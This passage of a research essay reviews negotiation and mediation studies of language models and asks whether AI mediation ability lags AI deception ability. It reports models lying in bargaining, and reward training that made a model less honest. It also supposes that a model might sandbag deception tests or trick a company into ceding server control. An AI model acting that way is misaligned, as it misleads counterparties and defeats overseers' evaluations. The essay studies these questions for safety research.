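| Model | Possible deals closed as buyer | Possible deals closed as seller | Price it would pay for our car | Price it would get for our car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
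| o3 | 98% | 96% | 70.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 92% | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 95% | 73.2 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 92% | 73.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 95% | 75.1 | 71.5 |

In the double auction with evenly spread price limits, fully rational parties complete 56% of the worthwhile sales. The comparison with the models is loose because the models had more rounds and knew past prices. The models may also have closed more deals by settling for less than a fully rational party would.

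As a seller, o3 opened at three times its limit, which would mean asking about 182 for the car, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it closed the fewest deals and paid the most. The instructions advised every model to open aggressively and pace its concessions, which a model can do with zero orders of belief attribution.

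When no deal could suit both sides, the models nearly always walked away. The main exceptions were two sellers facing o3. GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding a deal and getting a good share of it are different skills. In its house sale, the seller would take as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Two of the four small OpenAI models tested typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. When playing the seller, three of the four models often revealed their limit early, against instructions. Doing so makes it easy to find a price both sides will accept, but gives the buyer little reason to offer more.

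### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first trained the models to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. They then had the models bargain against GPT-4.1 and rewarded them for following the rules and for taking a larger share of the gains.

The first stage of training taught the models to hold out for better terms. Playing the buyer against GPT-4.1, the 8B model raised its share of the gains from 22% to 41%. But the 14B model, playing the seller, closed 49% of possible deals, down from 97%. After the second stage, the 8B model's share fell back to 20% and the 14B model's deal rate rose to 99%.

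In hopeless negotiations with o3-mini, an opponent it hadn't trained against, the 8B seller accepted losing deals 0.25% of the time after the first stage and 6.5% of the time after the second. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. A model got nothing for its share whether it walked away or accepted a losing deal, so it had no reason to prefer walking away.

The reward explains these large swings in the ability to reach agreements without any change in the models' theory of mind. Inferring a model's order of belief attribution from its deal rate would therefore have been badly misleading here.

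### Hidden demand in a supply chain

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared models' play with equilibrium play in a game where only one side has a secret. A seller makes goods for 30 a unit and a buyer resells them for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), and the seller thinks the two are equally likely.

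A buyer who expects high demand would like to pass for one who expects low demand, because the seller would then settle for less. In this game's equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts.

Nine models played against copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations where a profitable deal was always possible. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, ignoring losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and each extra round shrank the gains. After accounting for those losses, the models captured 66% of the possible gains, while equilibrium players would have captured 96%.

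Part of the delay came from sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units, close to the midpoint of the two demand levels. Sellers could instead have made an offer that separated the two kinds of buyer, which takes first-order reasoning about what each kind would accept.

More capable models captured more of the gains. The three flagship models captured 98.9% of the undiscounted gains and never accepted a contract that lost money. The three weakest captured 91.0% and accepted losing contracts in 19.2% of negotiations. The two models that don't reason before answering accepted nearly all of these losing contracts, which suggests that they failed at arithmetic or checking more than at understanding the other side.

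Liang and Xu also classified the models' written reasoning in each turn. Low-demand buyers tried to signal their low demand in an average of 65% of turns, compared with 22% for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones in 14% of turns, while low-demand buyers almost never reasoned this way. A buyer who thinks "If I order less, the seller will believe demand is low" is using first-order reasoning, because demand is a fact about the market. The reasoning becomes second-order if the buyer also considers what the seller will believe he is willing to pay.

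In theory, high-demand buyers have the most reason to imitate when they are impatient, but the models imitated least in that case. They used the right kind of reasoning but didn't adjust it to their incentives.

### Knowing what the other side wants

If weak theory of mind were holding these negotiators back, telling them what the other side wants should help. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more complicated car sale. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms, including the price, model, delivery date, warranty and trade-in allowance. Each copy had private weights for these terms. In some conditions, one or both also received a ranked list of the other's top priorities.

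The table shows average scores over 100 negotiations per condition, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is a party's ideal deal.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained and the seller lost. The same happened with DeepSeek-R1, although the seller's loss was smaller. When only the buyer had the list, it made almost no difference.

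The models' reasoning reflected the list. Another language model read it and checked which preferences they attributed to the other side. By the middle of a negotiation, over 70% of the informed buyers' attributions were correct. Models without a list did better than chance but clearly worse than the informed buyers, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models can keep track of preferences they are given than that they can infer them.

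To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues measured two things each time a model revised its offer. Its concession was

*c* = Σ max(0, *d*Δ),

summed over the terms it mentioned when reasoning about the other side. Here Δ is the change in its offer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* is +1 or −1, depending on which direction it thought the other side preferred. Its own gain, *g*, was the average change on its own top priorities, counted as positive when the change was in its favour.

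Suppose a seller's two priorities are a high price and a low trade-in allowance. If she cuts the price by 0.1 because she thinks the buyer wants that, *c* is 0.1 and *g* is −0.05. If she also cuts the trade-in allowance by 0.3, *g* rises to +0.1. A good negotiator would usually pair a concession with a gain like this. The models' average gain when they conceded was close to zero or negative, and it tended to be lowest for whichever side had the list. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost no increase in price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

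The researchers then required each model to write down a trade before every offer, naming something to give and something to ask for in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and informed pairs failed to agree 20% of the time, up from 13%. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered free accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but together they brought the parties no closer to a deal.

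The list gave the models the first-order thoughts they needed, such as "He wants a sedan most of all," and the instructions told them to ask for something in return whenever they gave the other side what it wanted. They would have passed a test on the other side's preferences, yet they still bargained badly. They lacked a consistent plan over several turns. Higher-order thoughts might have helped them bluff, but they were already failing at trades that need only first-order ones.

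Other results are similar. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, the party that knew both limits got the smaller share. The software agents in Colored Trails used their first-order models consistently, but even they could end up with less than a stubborn zero-order partner.

Knowledge of preferences improved the deals. When both sides had lists, the average distance from the nearest efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053, on the same scale as the scores. However, more of those pairs failed to agree (13%, compared with 5%). A mediator, who has no share to defend, might therefore find this knowledge more useful than a party does.

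Weaker models can negotiate better when they are helped to both take the other side's perspective and plan. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used negotiation exercises from business-school courses, in which each side's preferences and walk-away value are private. In a job negotiation, pairs of business students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint gain, pairs of GPT-5 agents 96%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80%. Adding prompts that made the agents track the other side's preferences and plan each round raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90% and GPT-5, which had little left to gain, to 97%.

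### A mediator in a heated dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) used a language model as a mediator. In their scenario, a buyer thinks he received the wrong basketball jersey, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle four issues: the refund, the two reviews and who apologises.

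GPT-4o always played the buyer, and 164 people played the seller. Of these, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were novices from an online recruitment site. For the AI mediator, a small model (GPT-5 mini) read each new message and decided whether to step in. If it did, GPT-5 wrote the mediator's message.

Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered. The buyer's points were fixed. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points, so they didn't have to infer what either side wanted, which is the hardest part of the job. The buyer gave 57 points to the refund and 14 to keeping his review up. The average seller gave 39 to avoiding a refund and 30 to having that review removed. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, their combined score on these two issues is 39 + 14 = 53.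 If the seller refunds in full and the buyer takes the review down, it is 57 + 30 = 87. A mediator can find this trade by adding up the points.

The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, and the human mediators at 7%. The results for agreement were much less clear:

| Mediator | Disputes that ended without a deal |
|---|---|
| AI | 47% |
| None | 54% |
| Human | 58% |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Hale and Gratch also tested whether the AI mediator raised the two sides' combined score when their priorities differed more, which leaves more room for trades. It seemed to, relative to the human mediators, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

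The evidence on emotion is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 afterwards. It didn't fall significantly after human mediators spoke, nor did it fall at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. A language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with human ratings for anger but not at all for fear.

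Calming someone down may take a first-order thought, such as "She feels accused of cheating him," or only a habit of restating complaints politely. The study doesn't show which. It compared the AI with novices, so it provides little evidence of how the AI would compare with a trained mediator.

### Simulated legal mediation

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes *AgentMediation*, a simulation in which language models play the mediator and all the parties. The researchers built it from 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court and ran over 14,000 mediations. The parties state their claims, the mediator proposes a solution based on the facts and the law, and they discuss it until they agree or give up. The researchers can make a party more competitive or accommodating, and can give the mediator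 a tool for searching the law.

Legal experts compared simulated and human mediations of 20 of the disputes and saw no difference on most points. They preferred the simulated mediator's first proposal in half of the disputes and the human's in a tenth, but the human mediators showed somewhat more awareness of fairness.

The mediator receives the established facts before proposing a solution, and the case files contain no secret limits. Much of the work, such as matching facts to legal rules, is therefore zero-order. Predicting which solution each party would accept could add a first-order thought about each. Chen and colleagues count a mediation as successful if every party accepts the final solution, but a party played by a model may accept terms that a person would refuse.

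### Keeping both sides' secrets

An information fiduciary is a third party that both sides can confide in and that must not use either side's secrets against it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. Half the pairs kept whatever deal they made. For the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it.

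The timing removes most of the reason to bluff. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide his deadline while the price is open, since the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, he can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too. What the mediator's proposal reveals also matters less, because a proposal about delivery dates can't reopen a price both sides have already secured.

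Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposal left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and added other terms, mostly about payment, timing and who would handle the transfer. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't.

Yang and Nyarko describe an earlier system that offered pairs a computed improvement but made them reopen the negotiation to get it. Only 21 of the 163 pairs with an inefficient deal reached a better one. The comparison makes GPT-4.1 look a little better than it should, because the earlier study scored the deals, while Yang and Nyarko relied on what people accepted and how they felt. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention, which the other group didn't get.

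The fiduciary didn't have to find a zone of agreement because the parties had already found one. It needed first-order thoughts about two people, such as "She wants the transfer done by Friday", and they could tell it these things directly.

### Which orders did anyone measure?

The next table gives one example per study of a thought that would help the model do its task. A model could often manage with a lower order of belief attribution or benefit from a higher one.

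| Study | A useful thought | Order | Did the researchers measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | "He'll believe my limit is 75" | 2 | No |
| Shah and colleagues | "If I name my limit, he'll know I'd take 225" | 2 | No |
| Liang and Xu | "She'll believe demand is low" | 1 | Partly, by classifying written reasoning |
| Cosentino and colleagues | "He wants a sedan most of all" | 1 | Yes, as accuracy about preferences |
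| Zhu and colleagues | "She cares more about location than salary" | 1 | No |
| Hale and Gratch | "She feels accused of cheating him" | 1 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | "He'd accept half the damages" | 1 | No |
| Yang and Nyarko | "She wants the transfer done by Friday" | 1 | No |

In the table, the only second-order thoughts are those of parties protecting or misstating their own limits. None of the mediators had to infer a secret limit from a bluffing party's statements, which is where the case for higher orders in mediation is strongest. The AI mediators' successes therefore show that a model can mediate usefully when someone has removed the need for that inference by showing it the preferences or settling the price first.

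These studies also provide little evidence on whether models that mediate well can deceive well. Neither Hale and Gratch nor Yang and Nyarko tested their mediators' ability to deceive. Zhu and colleagues measured joint gains and lying in the same models, but only as parties, not as mediators. Gemini 3 Pro lied at a rate of about 40%, while xAI's models had rates in the single digits or low double digits. Yet Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 both achieved larger joint gains than the business students. How often a model lies depends on its inclination as well as its ability, so these rates can't show which models would be best at lying.

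## Would the ability to mediate arrive after the ability to deceive?

The hypothesis about early warning combines a claim about orders with a claim about time. Even if mediation does need more orders of belief attribution than deception, that alone doesn't tell us which ability AI systems will acquire first. The inference needs four premises:

- Mediation takes more orders than deception of comparable difficulty.
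- AI systems gain orders in sequence, with noticeable gaps between them.
- Order is what limits both abilities, so a model can do each task once it has enough orders, and not before.
- The thresholds match. Mediation good enough to be useful and deception good enough to be harmful are about equally demanding examples of their kinds.

Suppose that models master second-order attribution in year 2, third-order in year 3 and fourth-order in year 4, and that a harmful lie requires two orders and useful mediation requires three. These numbers are all invented. The table shows how the dates when models can first deceive and mediate can change if one premise fails and the others hold.

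| Premise dropped | What happens instead | Harmful deception | Useful mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Mediation takes more orders | Mediation also takes two | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| Orders arrive in sequence | A new training method brings the second and third together | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| Order is the limit | Liars also need a reliable memory for their own stories, which models lack until year 4 | Year 4 | Year 3 |
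| The thresholds match | Only lies that fool a wary expert do real harm, and these take four orders | Year 4 | Year 3 |

The argument fails if a premise is false, but its conclusion could still be true. For instance, if both abilities depend on planning and mediation requires more of it, mediation will arrive later regardless of how many orders of belief attribution each ability needs.

Results for language models cast doubt on two of the premises. Models don't gain orders of belief attribution one at a time, since extended reasoning tripled their average score on fourth-order questions, and some models did better at third order than at second. The order a model can handle also isn't always what limits its bargaining, since models that knew what the other side wanted still bargained badly.

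### Why mediation might come later

A mediator has to satisfy both parties to a dispute and can't replace a difficult one, whereas a liar needs to fool only one person and can move on from anyone who doesn't believe him. If a model can find terms that any one party accepts 70% of the time, and the parties decide independently, both accept only 49% of the time. To reach agreement in 90% of disputes, the model would need each party to accept about 95% of the time. By contrast, a swindler who fools only one buyer in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts.

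This is a good reason to expect a lag, but the lag would be in reliability. A model could be capable of the same order of belief attribution when it tells its first harmful lie and when it becomes a dependable mediator. The size of the lag also depends on how we count successes. If we judged the mediator by its total over twenty disputes, as we did the swindler, settling about ten would look impressive.

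Training could further delay the ability to mediate. Developers can easily reward a model for making money because every sale leaves a record of the profit, and this kind of reward made the small model trained by Miceli-Barone and colleagues less honest. When a mediator misses a possible deal, there is no record of it, because only the parties know their limits. Developers can avoid this problem by training mediators on simulated parties whose limits the developers set.

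A mediator may also have to see through the parties' bluffs, which can take one more order of belief attribution than bluffing does. This is the only one of these reasons for a lag that depends on order, and it applies only if the parties bluff and the mediator has no simpler way to deal with the bluffing.

### Why it might not

A mediator often does not need to reason deeply about what others believe. Posting a price requires no belief attribution, and parties who trust a mediator may reveal their limits.

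*Who Should Know What?* (2026) shows that a mediator's success can depend heavily on what it knows. In 30 simulated markets, language-model agents trading two resources either negotiated directly or considered a mediator's proposal, which both had to accept. When the mediator had complete information about what the resources were worth to each agent, it came close to the largest possible total gain. When it had little or only rough information, direct negotiation did better, because the agents could learn from each other's proposals while the mediator had only the information it started with. Giving the self-interested agents precise values tended to worsen the deals they negotiated directly. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding a mediator, because the mediator's goal and instructions also differed from the agents'.

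People may be unable to give a mediator accurate information even if they want to. When Hale and Gratch asked the participants in their jersey dispute to state their priorities again afterwards, the correlation with their original answers was only 0.58. Some participants may have changed their minds during the argument, but then a mediator relying on their first answers would have had partly outdated information.

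Deception seems harder when the target is on guard. Hagendorff (2024) found that GPT-4 chose the deceptive option 99% of the time in simple scenarios, but only 71% of the time when the target expected to be deceived, even with step-by-step reasoning. This drop doesn't show that an extra order of attribution makes deception harder, because both tasks may need only one order, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. But a swindler facing an expert may well need to think, "She suspects I want her to believe the car is sound", which is third-order. A mediator whose parties state their limits honestly needs no more than first-order attribution.

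The comparison also depends on how much harm a lie has to do before it counts. Zhu and colleagues found that in deals that benefited both sides, the model that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains. A one-standard-deviation difference in how often the two sides lied went with an extra 1.9 percentage points, or about $37 in our car sale. This is a correlation, so the lies may not have caused it. If a $37 lie counts as harmful, harmful deception by AI arrived some time ago. If we mean something like tricking a company into giving up control of its servers, we should compare that with mediating something equally hard, such as a disputed merger.

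The two abilities might also arrive together, because they rely on the same skills. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that cooperating with someone whose interests partly conflict with your own requires sending messages that others believe are honest, and distinguishing honest messages from deceptive ones. These skills also help people who want to coerce others.

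Dafoe and colleagues also note that skill at "recursive mind-reading", their term for reasoning about nested beliefs, can be critical for cooperation in some cases and undermine it in others. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, in which cooperation can unravel from the last round backwards through the same kind of reasoning that ended the union's strike. In a ten-round game, this reasoning requires ten layers of knowledge about the game's length, and players with fewer layers may keep cooperating. Gaining an order could therefore make some agreements harder to reach, which is another reason not to assume that mediation improves steadily as orders increase.

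### Being able to mediate and being trusted to

Even if a model could mediate as well as the best human, two rival companies might refuse to use it. They would want to know that it was neutral and would keep their secrets, and that someone would enforce the deal. A liar also needs trust, but only from the target. People may therefore start using AI mediators long after AI systems become able to mediate, however many orders of belief attribution mediation needs.

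Recent writing on AI and coordination is mostly about these obstacles. *Freeing Thucydides* is a speculative 2026 essay on whether AI could help rival states agree to give up military power. It argues that wars happen because states can't commit to the agreements they would prefer, and because they hide or misrepresent the private information they need to find those agreements. It proposes an enforcer that can punish cheating and can safely receive and verify secrets. For example, rival AI systems could inspect each other's inner workings or train a successor together.

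A mediator that can verify a claim has less need to work out why someone might lie about it, so verification could replace some higher-order reasoning, as a posted price does. But this kind of mediator would come too late to warn of dangerous AI, because it would need control of weapons to enforce the deal. The essay doesn't say when such settlements would become possible. They might not need superhuman intelligence, but building trust and methods of verification could be slow, and one state might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime.

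Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the order of events as something people can change. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that automated negotiation could help AI companies and countries find alternatives to racing each other, partly by processing private information confidentially. It argues that speeding up a helpful tool by even a few months could be enough for it to arrive before the danger it is meant to reduce. Besides better models, speeding up a tool might take a brand people trust, good privacy technology, or institutions ready to adopt it. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) likewise separates the technology a change requires from the time people take to deploy and adopt it.

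Some deals might also depend on when AI tools for arbitration and enforcement arrive. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the US and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. If the tools arrived after one side had pulled ahead, that side would have less reason to agree.

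Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly improve our ability to handle AI risk but can't yet disempower humanity. He suggests that helping people coordinate, for instance by negotiating for them, may take less capability than doing research on AI safety. He also considers that there may be no sweet spot, and notes that the ability to disempower humanity could even come before the ability to help this much. One commenter called treating capability as a single quantity an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. The same criticism applies to ranking models by how many orders of belief attribution they can handle.

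Other critics doubt that coordination will improve in time. A reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that rising stakes could make the fear of losing intolerable and lead to war, and wanted the essay to address whether AI improves coordination faster than it increases the risk of someone taking everything. The post *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* suggests that AI's skill at gathering and passing on information might transform coordination before AI starts to improve itself rapidly. A commenter replied that people have worked hard on coordination problems for a long time, so they are "probably the last thing to be solved, or not at all".

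These arguments rest on general considerations, and they concern whether the world's coordination problems get solved. Governments could fail to agree on AI even with an excellent mediator, or agree without one. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that it is incredibly hard to coordinate on not building more dangerous AI. She notes that four of the people who seem caught up in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

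### What a late sign is good for

A model that brings two bluffing parties together by working out what each believes about the other can very probably lie about a limit. Skill at mediation would therefore be a poor early warning of the ability to deceive, but useful evidence that a model already has it. This evidence would be most valuable if we couldn't trust direct tests of deception, because a model with hidden aims might lie badly on purpose during a test but would have less reason to mediate badly.

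If the ability to mediate arrives after the ability to deceive, good mediation is evidence that a model can deceive, but a model that mediates poorly may still be an excellent liar. Even good mediation reveals little about deception if the model just posted a price or worked from honest lists of priorities.

Even if the ability to mediate arrives after the ability to deceive, its early development could also warn that deception is coming. Suppose we score both abilities out of 100, each starts to matter at 80, and both scores rise by 10 points a year, with mediation always 20 points behind. Mediation then reaches 80 two years after deception does, but it passes 40 two years before deception reaches 80. Anyone who knew the usual gap could therefore treat a mediation score of 40 as a warning. Tracking the deception score directly would be simpler, provided that models didn't hide their skill.

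### A test that could settle it

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation and AI, has called for ways to measure cooperative abilities in leading AI systems. It has also called for research on how far developers can advance beneficial abilities ahead of others. Existing experiments don't compare mediation with deception under the same conditions.

A better test would give the same models both jobs in the same car sale. As a seller, a model would try to mislead a buyer about its own limit. As a mediator, it would talk privately to a buyer and a seller who both exaggerate, then suggest a price or declare that no deal is possible. The other parties would be software agents with a fixed order of belief attribution, from zero to three, and both jobs would use the same range of limits and the same number of messages. A software buyer can store its estimate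 of the seller's limit as a number, so researchers could check whether the seller had created a false belief or only bargained hard.

To put both jobs on one scale, researchers could measure how far a model gets from a simple script towards the best possible result:

score = (model's result − script's result) / (best result − script's result).

The best possible result is what a player could achieve by reading the other agents' programs. If limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the agents accept any price that beats their limit, a mediator that always posts a price of 50 gains 12.5 on average, and the best possible average is 16.7. A model that gains 15 covers 60% of the gap between those two figures, so it scores 0.6. The seller's script could exaggerate by the same amount every time. If that script earned 6, the best possible result was 11 and the model earned 9, the model would also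 score 0.6.

Researchers should also report the unscaled results. A mediator that only matches the posted price scores zero on the scaled measure, even though it secures 75% of the possible gains, which many people would call useful.

Researchers can't set how many orders of belief a language model attributes, but they can supply an attribution it may be missing, such as "He believes the seller's limit is 70". If its score rises, the model probably lacked that attribution. If the score doesn't change, something else is limiting it. To separate depth (the number of orders) from breadth (the number of people whose beliefs must be tracked), researchers would need to have some sellers deceive two buyers who compare notes, and tell some mediators one party's limit in advance.

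The models should include versions saved at different points in the same training run, since the hypothesis is about which ability appears first. Each version should get equal practice at mediating and deceiving, and should be told clearly that bluffing is allowed, because a model that declines to lie may still be able to.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Models learn to deceive first, and supplying the missing thoughts closes the gap | Mediation lags because it needs more orders |
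| The gap disappears when both jobs involve the same number of hidden limits or targets | Mediation lags because it involves more people |
| The gap remains in every version | Mediation lags because of planning, reliability or something else |
| Both abilities appear together, or mediation appears first | Mediation doesn't lag, at least in this kind of bargaining |

Publishing the test might change its result. Forethought notes that benchmarks tend to speed up progress on whatever they measure, and recommends them as a way to improve negotiation tools. Researchers could therefore release the mediation tasks for developers to train on and keep the deception tasks private. They would need to compare the two abilities first, since training on one set would make later comparisons unfair.
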